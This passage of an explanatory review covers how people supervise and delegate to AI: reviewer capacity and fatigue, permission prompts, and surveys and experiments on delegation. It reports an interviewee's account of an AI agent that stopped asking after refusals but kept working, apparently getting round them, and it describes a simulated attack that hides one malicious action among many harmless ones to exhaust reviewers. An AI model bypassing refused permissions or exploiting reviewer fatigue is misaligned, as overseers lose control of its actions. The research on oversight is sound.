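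*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes a similar case, in which AI triples the applications to a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Naito also points out that if the hours of review an institution needs grow by a fixed percentage each year, and it adds a fixed number of reviewers each year, the work must eventually exceed what the reviewers can do. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers at the start postpones that point by only 2.6 years if the institution hires nobody afterwards, and slowing the growth helps more.

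Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis and restricts the argument to fields where outsiders can submit as much as they like and no computer can check the result. Patent offices fit that description, but the benefits agency fits it less well because it decides how often to recheck a claim. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the worry to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating work falls with the cost of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. Formal proofs are an exception because computers can check them.

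More reliable software also makes the reviewers' own mistakes matter more. Suppose they wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions they read, or about 18 a day. They would then make about three such mistakes for every error they catch with the original software, and 33 with the better software. The claimants might be better off without the reviewers unless somebody can easily correct those mistakes.

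Checking also becomes less efficient, because catching one error now takes 56 hours of reading, up from about five and a half. Lijo calculates when a worker should stop checking an AI's drafts to minimise total time, including the time other people later spend on missed errors. The worker should stop when the error rate falls below a threshold, which is the average time it takes to find an error divided by the extra time it takes to deal with a missed error rather than repair it during checking. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but 600 to sort out later, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

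When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a worker who knows that rate checks just enough that errors remain in 0.85% of drafts. A better AI then saves the worker time but does not improve the finished work. Below the threshold, the worker stops checking, and quality improves only as the AI does. If the worker thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, checking can take about 12 minutes less per draft while the total loss rises by 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer. As predicted, it checked less when told that the drafts contained fewer errors, but it switched between checking and not checking instead of adjusting gradually.

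### Reviewers who tire

All these calculations hold the reviewers' detection rate constant throughout the day. But detection falls during a long, dull watch, as Bainbridge argued. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. People who receive many harmless requests may also start to approve them by habit, without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Fatigue would make little difference to the number of errors the agency's reviewers catch when they pick files at random. If their detection rate fell steadily from 60% at the start of a shift to 30% at the end, they would catch four errors a day instead of five, because most errors are in files that nobody opens. Fatigue would matter more if they used the risk score to choose files, because they would then see most of the errors. They would catch 27 a day instead of 36.

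*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models fatigue in people who supervise AI agents through permission prompts, which are requests to approve an action before the agent runs it. The simulated reviewer recognises every dangerous action for a fixed number of requests. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, having labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking.

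When the reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sends them 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous actions get through. Sending every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sends 72% of the actions.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious system that checks with a person on 88% of routine actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. With a system that checks on 26% of them, the chance stays at zero until there have been about 100 harmless actions.

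These figures depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured in people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), an earlier source of the idea, assumes a different curve, on which reviewers improve as they warm up and then get worse. That curve leaves out short-term recovery, and neither curve describes a reviewer who gets a break between requests.

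Asking a person to check more can make a system less safe even without fatigue. Suppose a manager at the agency sends the reviewers all 20,000 cases instead of the 1,800 with the highest risk scores. If they review cases in the order they arrive, they still read 1,800, but they catch about five errors instead of 36. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the broader problem of agents working faster than people can review, which gets worse as the number of agents grows.

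### Errors that share a cause

Suppose the agency's software makes no errors on 19 days out of 20, but on the twentieth a bad update wrongly stops 2,000 payments. The software still averages 100 errors a day, and if the reviewers judge each case separately, the formula still gives the correct average number of errors they catch, but neither average describes what happens on any single day.

On the bad day, about 180 of the 1,800 cases the reviewers open are wrong. If they recognise 60% of these, they find 108 similar errors, and someone will surely suspect the update long before the 108th. The agency can then reverse all 2,000 decisions, including the ones nobody read. So errors with a shared cause can be easier to supervise than scattered ones.

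Reviewers can also miss all the errors for the same reason. If the software mistakes back pay for a permanent rise in income, and the file shows only the resulting figure, a reviewer may confirm all 180 cases. Suppose the reviewers have a 60% chance of noticing the fault at all. An average of 40 errors a day then get through, fewer than the 95 in the original example, but they occur as 2,000 stopped payments on one day in 50.

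A second checker also adds less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If one program reads every case and catches 60 of 100 errors, a second program that is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes leaves 16 uncaught, while one that misses the same errors leaves all 40. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can therefore create false confidence.

### When to take back control

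In longer tasks, one error can cause the next. An AI agent that misreads a failed software test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of that edit. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. If each error causes 0.5 further errors on average, an original error leads to an average of two errors in total, including itself. If each causes 0.8, the total is five, so catching the original error early is worth much more.

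Yan and colleagues first tested whether past errors help predict later ones. Models that included the recent history of errors predicted new data better than models that left it out, both on records of coding agents at work and on a benchmark of 950 task runs. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors were provisional. Better prediction also does not prove that one error causes another, since errors may cluster because part of a task is hard.

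They then simulated a supervisor who can either direct the work, with help from an AI, or let the AI work alone. Human control costs more, but checking makes errors less likely to trigger others. The supervisor learned by trial and error when to switch. In simulations that began with the AI in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time when errors triggered others at half the baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its baseline reduced the human's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%.

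The best amount of supervision therefore shifts from almost none to most of the time with fairly modest changes in quantities that few organisations have measured. Fatigue plays no part in this result, because the simulated human does not tire. But the supervisor learns of every error as soon as it happens, so the simulation leaves out the agency's main difficulty. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that, with delays, errors could build up before anyone takes over.

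### Reviewers with little reason to check

Even a well-rested and capable reviewer may not check, because checking takes effort and seldom changes the decision. Economists first studied this problem in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project, and a boss can spend effort to find out which project is best for her. If she finds out, she chooses that project. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because it will probably benefit her somewhat and a project picked blindly could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could have refused.

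A boss looks harder for the best project when she has more to gain from finding it herself. Suppose her subordinate's favourite project brings her 80% of the best possible profit on average. If he finds a project half the time, she gets 40% of the best profit without looking, so finding the best project herself would gain her the other 60%. If he finds one 90% of the time, she would gain only 28%. A more capable subordinate therefore gets less scrutiny, as does one who shares the boss's attention with many others or whose proposal needs an urgent answer.

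Aghion and Tirole find that a firm can benefit from overloading its bosses, because subordinates who expect less interference work harder to find good projects. An agency that delegates to software still loses control but gets little of this benefit, because software does not work harder when its supervisor is busy.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an employee who works alongside an AI. In one version, the AI decides whenever it finds the best option, and otherwise the organisation relies on the employee. The better the AI, the less often the employee's work matters, and the less effort he or she makes. In their simplest example, an AI that finds the answer with probability r reduces the employee's own chance of finding one to 1 − r. If the employee's choice is worth 80% of the best option, the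 organisation can expect

$$r + 0.8 \times (1 - r)^2$$

as a share of the best possible result. Without an AI, r is 0 and the organisation gets 80%. With an AI that succeeds half the time, it gets only 70%, and it is no better off than before until the AI succeeds 75% of the time. An organisation may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or none, until a much better one is available. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models the same tension between an AI's accuracy and human effort.

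The result depends on how strongly the employee's effort responds, and it would be weaker for a conscientious employee. The basic model also leaves out the serious danger that a wrong answer that looks right will mislead the employee. In the model, the AI either finds the best option or finds nothing.

Because it is hard to see how carefully someone reads, an employer might encourage vigilance by paying a bonus for each error caught. At the agency, a reviewer who catches one error in 333 cases needs a bonus of about £33 to earn 10p a case. After the software improves to make a tenth as many errors, the bonus has to be £333. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant also rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable.

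An organisation that seldom needs its reviewers' skills may also let them fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, and which pays for as much practice as seems worthwhile. In the paper's numerical example, staff with the least informative checker detect 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, they detect 99.3% while it works, but the organisation stops paying for routine practice, and they detect only 21.5% when the checker fails.

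This result comes from an assumed loss of skill, not from fatigue or carelessness. The organisation foresees the loss and accepts it to save money. Once the checker fails, retraining closes most of the difference within ten model periods. Until then, the staff can compensate by being more suspicious. If they wrongly flag 20% of correct work instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of the errors, but somebody has to deal with four times as many false alarms.

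## Surveys and interviews: the reasons people give for delegating

Workers who want to hand a task to AI often say the task is repetitive. There is much less survey evidence that people delegate because a task is complex, partly because researchers have rarely asked about problems that require more computation than a person can do.

### Repetitive work

Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Each worker first answered questions aloud about their job and how they imagined using AI. They then considered tasks they had done in their own occupation, including whether they enjoyed each one and whether they might lose their job to AI. After that, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks.

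Workers who rated automating a task at 3 or higher could tick any of six reasons. In 69.38% of these answers, they said automation would free up time for higher-value work. They cited the task's repetitiveness or tedium in 46.6%, better quality also in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. People could want to free up time for almost any reason, since a clerk may want an hour back because the work is dull, because it is hard or because other work is waiting.

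The tasks with the highest ratings suggest that tedium matters a good deal. Tax preparers rated scheduling appointments 5, the maximum, and payroll clerks rated recording pay corrections 4.6. Most of the top 20 tasks involve keeping records, backing up files or sending routine messages. But these rankings are rough, because the survey averaged no more than about eight ratings per task.

The workers were also judging an imaginary AI that could do the whole task, so their answers do not show that they would use one that makes mistakes. Their wishes also did not match how people were using AI at the time. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Claude around the start of 2025, although early adopters in a few fields may have dominated that use.

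For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia and Cerquitelli (2026) collected ratings of 171 workplace tasks from 202 workers. The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted to delegate it and the less human oversight they thought it needed. But a task that seems pointless to the person doing it can matter a great deal to someone else. A payroll clerk may find pay corrections dull, for example, but an employee can be underpaid if an AI gets one wrong.

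### Complex work

Shao and colleagues also offered workers "complicated or difficult" as a reason, but they do not list it among the common ones. Their method could not have revealed much about complexity, because workers rated only tasks they already did. For example, an inspector at the benefits agency could say whether she would like help with her route, but nobody there could rate the task of comparing every possible order of 20 addresses, because nobody there has ever done it.

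When researchers ask about difficulty directly, people mostly prefer to keep difficult tasks for themselves. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors determine what people would delegate: their motivation for doing the task, its difficulty, the risk if it goes wrong and their trust in the AI. To test their expectation that people would delegate difficult tasks more readily, they collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, from jury duty to reading a child a bedtime story, through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In half of the responses, people imagined doing the task themselves, and in the other half, asking someone else to do it.

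Trust in the AI's ability predicted the answers best, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.59 in the two halves, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The more social skill or creativity a task seemed to need, the less people wanted to delegate it. The effort and expertise it required, its risk, and people's motivation had no statistically reliable effect. When people imagined asking someone else to do the task, they were slightly more willing to involve AI if they doubted that person's ability, one result that did match what Lubars and Tan had expected.

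Managers are also more reluctant to delegate complex work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly assigned some managers to consider standardised tasks and others complex tasks requiring professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers who considered complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. They also rated human oversight as more important, but only by 0.15 points.

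The tasks people want to keep are complex in the sense that they mostly call for judgement, social skill or creativity, and often have no agreed standard for a right answer. In computer science, "complex" usually describes problems that take a lot of computation, such as route planning, and an inspector who leaves that to software gives up little judgement. These results therefore count against the broad idea that people hand over whatever they find hard, but they do not rule out that people delegate decisions that take too much computation.

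*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would accept more AI autonomy on demanding tasks but less where they were responsible for the outcome.

### Managers' reasons and workers' reasons

Managers in Rost and Stephany's experiment compare AI with hiring someone, while workers in the survey by Shao and colleagues compare it with doing the task themselves. Dull work is unpleasant for the worker, whereas the manager has to pay someone to do it. The experiment shows which tasks managers would rather give to AI, but not whether they care most about cost, a backlog or speed.

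The managers also expected AI to reduce hiring, especially of entry-level workers. If they are right, fewer people will learn the work well enough to supervise it later. Bainbridge feared the same would happen with the next generation of plant operators.

Workers care about speed too. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 software developers who use AI agents to write code. A common reason for using them was finishing tasks faster for 80.3% and getting rid of tedious or repetitive work for 63.5%. One developer thought the AI created more work than it saved, but said that developers were "very pressured to use it".

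How much people delegate may depend more on the person than on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, differences between tasks explained about 5% of the variation in how much workers wanted automation. A good deal of the remaining variation in both surveys is noise. Still, two people in the same office may well give the same software very different amounts of autonomy, so a manager who knows only the task cannot tell how closely anyone is supervising the software.

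### Handing over the work and keeping the final say

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about tasks in everyday life as well as work. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas, including travel, health and personal finance. They wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), the average amount they wanted AI to do ranged from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel. Trust in the AI was again the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted, and those who expected to save money wanted slightly more.

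People who wanted the AI to do at least part of a task also described how it should do it. In 48.0% of the 2,156 usable answers, they wanted it to carry out the task itself, and in 66.2% they wanted it to help or work alongside them. About a quarter included both. One person wanted an AI to adjust their health routine "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. However, people explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did in only 8.8% of the answers. Others may have taken that right for granted, but these answers do not show that most people would insist on it.

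Shao and colleagues found a similar wish to stay involved. In 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%), workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mistakenly gives this figure as a share of workers. Workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on about a quarter. The tasks where workers wanted less involvement are the most worrying for supervision, though the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

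Nearly all of these studies of workers and the public recruited people online. Most of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents already used AI often. The respondents were also imagining the agents, so they had not experienced the effort of approving each agent's work.

Delegating work while keeping the final say is easier when people rarely have to approve anything and can easily judge what they are approving. Another of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted an AI to find times for an appointment but to ask before confirming one. That is a single question, which a person can answer by checking their diary. A software developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Taken literally, that is 360 requests an hour, and reading each one for five seconds would take half the hour.

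### How developers answer permission prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Practitioners judged requests mainly by rough signs of risk. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant a request if the agent only needed to read something. Most were less willing to let it delete files (69.2%) or do something that did not seem to fit the task (67.3%), and 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data.

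| What practitioners said about permission prompts | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| I check the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. At least a fifth of respondents therefore said they paid close attention but did not say they read the requests carefully.

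People stop reading for several reasons. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver some work and decided to test the result without reading anything. Others paid less attention when the agent was working in an isolated environment, which may be sensible because it can do less damage there. A high approval rate alone, such as the 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore cannot show how many approvals are careless.

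Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. About half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Each group had only about 100 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Developers also had to do this for only one of the seven types to be counted. The share for any single type was lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

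Even among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the difference remained. Developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in the code, looked more closely at four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives them something concrete to check.

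Supervision is also hard work. Agents reduced the workload of 83% of the developers, but 63% found at least five of the survey's ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these developers keep formal authority over the code but give up some real authority.

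All of this evidence is self-reported, and people may be describing themselves too favorably. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because respondents had finished suspiciously fast. Developers could well approve a larger share of requests without reading them than these surveys indicate.

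Even refusing a request may not stop an agent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing or a way to undo its actions. Being able to undo an action would help even a developer who had approved it without reading it, if somebody noticed the mistake in time. But only 20% of the developers kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them.

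## Experiments on when people hand a decision over

In experiments, people usually come close to the best answer to a complex problem without finding it. Difficulty makes them rely on a machine a little more in some tasks and a little less in others. When they can choose which cases to hand over, they often choose badly because they misjudge which ones they will get wrong.

### How people cope with complexity on their own

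In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016), Murawski and Bossaerts gave 20 people eight versions of the knapsack problem, the NP-hard problem that the benefits agency's inspector faces when choosing investigations. Each person tried each version twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. They clicked on items to add or remove them, and the screen showed the total weight and value, so they did not have to add these up. They earned up to $4 an attempt, depending on how close they came to the best possible value.

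People found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, ranging from 2.7% on the hardest version to 74.4% on the easiest. Trial and error with the same number of tries would have worked about 10% of the time. People did worse when there were more items and when the value-per-weight shortcut was less helpful. They tended to start with that shortcut and seldom removed items they had added early, so poor early choices often led to a poor result.

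Even so, the average submission was worth 97.4% of the best possible value, against 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random. For the inspector whose best plan would recover £4,800, a 2.6% shortfall is about £125. That is a weak reason to buy software to plan one inspector's week, but a better one when there are thousands of such choices. The experiment used lists that fit on one screen, so it does not show how much people would lose on a list of hundreds of items.

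People who found the best set often did not seem to know it. Of those who succeeded on their first attempt at a version, 31.2% failed on their second. Some may have forgotten their answer, but anyone sure it was the best would have had good reason to remember it. If people cannot recognise the best plan when they have made it themselves, they will probably struggle to recognise it when software proposes it.

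Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether people find the same kinds of cases hard in different problems. They recruited 24 people to solve 3-SAT, presented as a puzzle with switches and light bulbs, and 23 to look for routes between cities on a map. They compared the results with earlier ones on the knapsack problem. Every question was yes-or-no, such as whether any route of at most a given length visits all the cities.

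| Problem | Size | Time limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Shortest route | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

These averages mean little by themselves, because the researchers chose sizes and time limits that made the first two problems neither too easy nor too hard, and guessing would get about half the answers right. The differences between questions are more informative. Questions are hardest for both people and computers when the requirements are strict enough that a solution is about as likely to exist as not. Compared with easier questions, the odds of answering these correctly were about an eighth as high for routes, a fifth as high for 3-SAT and a quarter as high for the knapsack. In the two tasks where people could choose how long to spend, they generally spent longer on the hard questions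 and still did worse.

The route questions resemble a supervisor's job, because a reviewer checking whether the agency's software missed a shorter route also has to judge whether a route below a certain length exists. People found this hardest when the limit was close to the length of the shortest route, and this closeness explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between route questions. A reviewer should therefore find it easier to spot a very bad route than one that is slightly too long. With 20 addresses, supervising the route planner may be more feasible than Bainbridge's "impossible task" suggests, although a real inspector also has to allow for traffic and appointment times.

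### Whether difficulty makes people rely on machines

Neither of these experiments let people hand the problem to a machine. In the survey by Lubars and Tan, difficulty had no reliable effect on what people said they would delegate. But *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites work by Jin and Uchida in which people were more inclined to delegate difficult tasks, especially when trust and motivation were high. Much of this research records what people say they prefer, which may differ from what they do during a task.

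*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments in which about 1,500 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds. Each person saw five easy photographs and five hard ones, with crowds of 15 to 5,000. After a first estimate, they received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. The advice was the same in both cases, so only the label could cause a difference in how people used it.

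The experimenters measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Suppose someone first guesses 200 and the advice is 300. Staying at 200 gives a weight of 0, moving to 250 gives 0.5, and adopting 300 gives 1.

In the first experiment, each person saw only one of the two labels. People gave the algorithm's advice 0.108 more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs, and the difference was 0.036 larger on hard ones. In the second experiment, everyone saw both labels. The difference on easy photographs was too small to be reliable, but it was again larger on hard ones, by 0.038. In the third experiment, it was 0.037 larger on hard photographs than on easy ones.

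The result is consistent, but the effect is small. For someone who first guesses 1,000 and receives advice of 2,000, an extra weight of 0.036 moves the final estimate by 36 people. Difficulty had a much larger effect on how people used advice in general. In the first experiment, they gave the crowd's advice 0.132 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. Most of the extra reliance on the algorithm for hard photographs therefore came from people relying more on advice in general.

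The advice in the first two experiments was always correct. In the third, half of the advice gave double the correct number. People gave this bad advice less weight, by 0.11 when it was labeled as coming from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was labeled as coming from the algorithm. But the regression results imply that they did so mainly on easy photographs, and gave good and bad advice about the same weight on hard ones. If that holds elsewhere, people rely on a machine most when they are least able to notice that it is wrong.

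Other experiments have produced conflicting results about difficulty. Bogert and colleagues mention one by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in which difficulty had no effect on people's preference for algorithmic advice, and another in which people relied on a machine less as questions got harder. For the second study, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues analysed an eight-month tournament in which volunteers forecast political and economic outcomes, such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won. Only some of the volunteers saw a computer's forecast.

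Abeliuk and colleagues compared the two groups and estimated that people who saw the computer's forecast gave it an average weight of only 0.14, and their own prior opinion 0.86. The forecast's weight was about 0.02 lower on questions that were one standard deviation harder. The more skilled half of the forecasters relied on it more than the less skilled half, giving it a weight of about 0.15 compared with about 0.07.

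The type of difficulty may explain the conflict. A program trained on thousands of photographs should count a large crowd better than a person can, but an exchange rate that people struggle to predict may be just as hard for a computer. Relying more on a machine makes sense when a problem is hard only for people. The methods also differed, in that Bogert and colleagues recorded each person's opinion before and after the advice, while Abeliuk and colleagues had to infer the earlier opinion from people who never saw the computer's forecast.

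Researchers have long disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described "algorithm aversion": people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost more confidence in it than in a person who made mistakes at the same task, even when the algorithm performed better. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, and called this "algorithm appreciation". Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) argue in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* that the two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied reactions to errors and did not find a general distrust of algorithms. In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, people showed both effects, giving the algorithm more weight overall but penalising its bad advice more heavily.

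This kind of aversion depends on seeing the machine's errors. A clerk at the benefits agency who never learns which payments the software wrongly stopped has no reason to lose confidence in it.

### Whether people hand over the right cases

Delegation works best when people keep the cases they will get right and hand over the rest. Fügener and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels, such as breeds of dog. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program, labelled 77 of them correctly. In the first experiment, 449 people earned five cents for each correct label. About a third of them could pass any photograph to GoogLeNet, whose answer then counted as theirs. This group knew how accurate GoogLeNet was overall but did not see its answers.

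| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, delegating to a person when unsure | 87.0% |

The difference between 71.7% and 74.0% could be due to chance. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found a clearer gain of about five percentage points from being able to delegate in a later experiment with 604 people, described in an earlier version of the work, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (2019). But people who delegated did not reliably beat the AI working alone in any of the experiments.

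The AI delegated much better, using a very simple rule. It gave each possible label a score, used as an estimate of the chance that the label was right. If the highest score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the photograph went to a person. The researchers calculated the results afterwards by combining the AI's answers with those of 146 people who had each labelled every photograph. Only three of the 146 combinations did worse than the AI alone. Even if every photograph that either the AI or the person could label correctly had gone to the one who would get it right, average accuracy would have been only about 90%.

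Among photographs that at least 70% of people could label correctly, people sensibly delegated the harder ones more often. Among the rest, difficulty made no difference to how often they delegated.

People might have delegated badly because they disliked the AI or had no good strategy, so Fügener and colleagues ran another experiment with 453 people. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate whenever their rating was below 4. This group delegated 34% of the photographs, against 13% in the group without advice. Its accuracy was only about two percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. For a third group, the researchers automatically delegated the photographs people were uncertain about, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher than in the group without advice.

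The problem was that people's certainty ratings on hard photographs bore little relation to how likely they were to be right. When people without advice felt fully certain and kept a photograph instead of delegating it, they still got 13% wrong. Fügener and colleagues wrote that people "did not know what they did not know". The researchers also told some people after each of 50 photographs whether they had been right, but on the next 50 these people were no more accurate and delegated no more often than others.

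The AI's success depended on how well its scores matched its accuracy. On photographs from the same database as its training images, its average score was 0.769, almost exactly the share it got right. A program can be much worse at predicting its own errors on unfamiliar material. This arrangement also limits supervision, because a person who sees only the cases the AI is unsure about cannot catch its confident mistakes.

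Reviewers who choose which of a machine's decisions to check may face the same difficulty as people who choose which decisions to delegate. If they feel certain about a hard case, they have little reason to check it.

### Repeated tasks and beliefs that persist

There is less experimental evidence on repetition. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, October 2026) reports a study of 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer science and engineering students. Participants watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI, rated their trust in it, and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

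People chose to check the result in 58.7% of the 392 responses, to reject the AI in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive task, after adjusting for trust. If that rate held for all seven tasks, the odds would be about 3.3 times as high on the last as on the first. Someone who started with a 10% chance of delegating fully would end with a chance of about 27%. But the study was small, and the true increase in the odds per task could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%.

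The increase may have come from people getting tired, getting better at the task, or becoming more comfortable with the AI. Chiatti and colleagues could not separate these effects because all three develop as the session goes on. Trust showed no similar trend. The first 31 participants also saw the videos in a fixed order, so each position in the session always had the same video. Adjusting for the video left the estimate almost unchanged, at 24%.

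A break halfway through might help to distinguish fatigue from learning, since it would restore a tired person's energy without erasing what they had learned. The experiment would also need to let people save work by delegating. In this study, people who said they would delegate still had to complete the next task themselves, so even a tired participant gained nothing by it. Seven videos in about 15 minutes are also much less monotonous than checking hundreds of benefit claims a day.

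Trust was much more strongly associated with delegation than repetition was. When someone's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. Still, people did not want to delegate fully in 79% of the responses where they gave one of the two highest trust ratings. As in the surveys, they wanted to keep the final say, but people who intend to check an answer may not do it, because checking takes effort.

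*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI on three tasks. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, people either gave their own answer or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

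Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, requires. Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being right and holds that opinion as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. One correct answer should raise their estimate by about 4.5 percentage points, but a typical participant would have raised it by about 2.4.

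People also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If their estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy was completely different in the two tasks. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for these beliefs, the AI's real accuracy in the earlier task made no further difference. At the benefits agency, a clerk who has seen the software plan good routes may therefore expect too much of its income checks.

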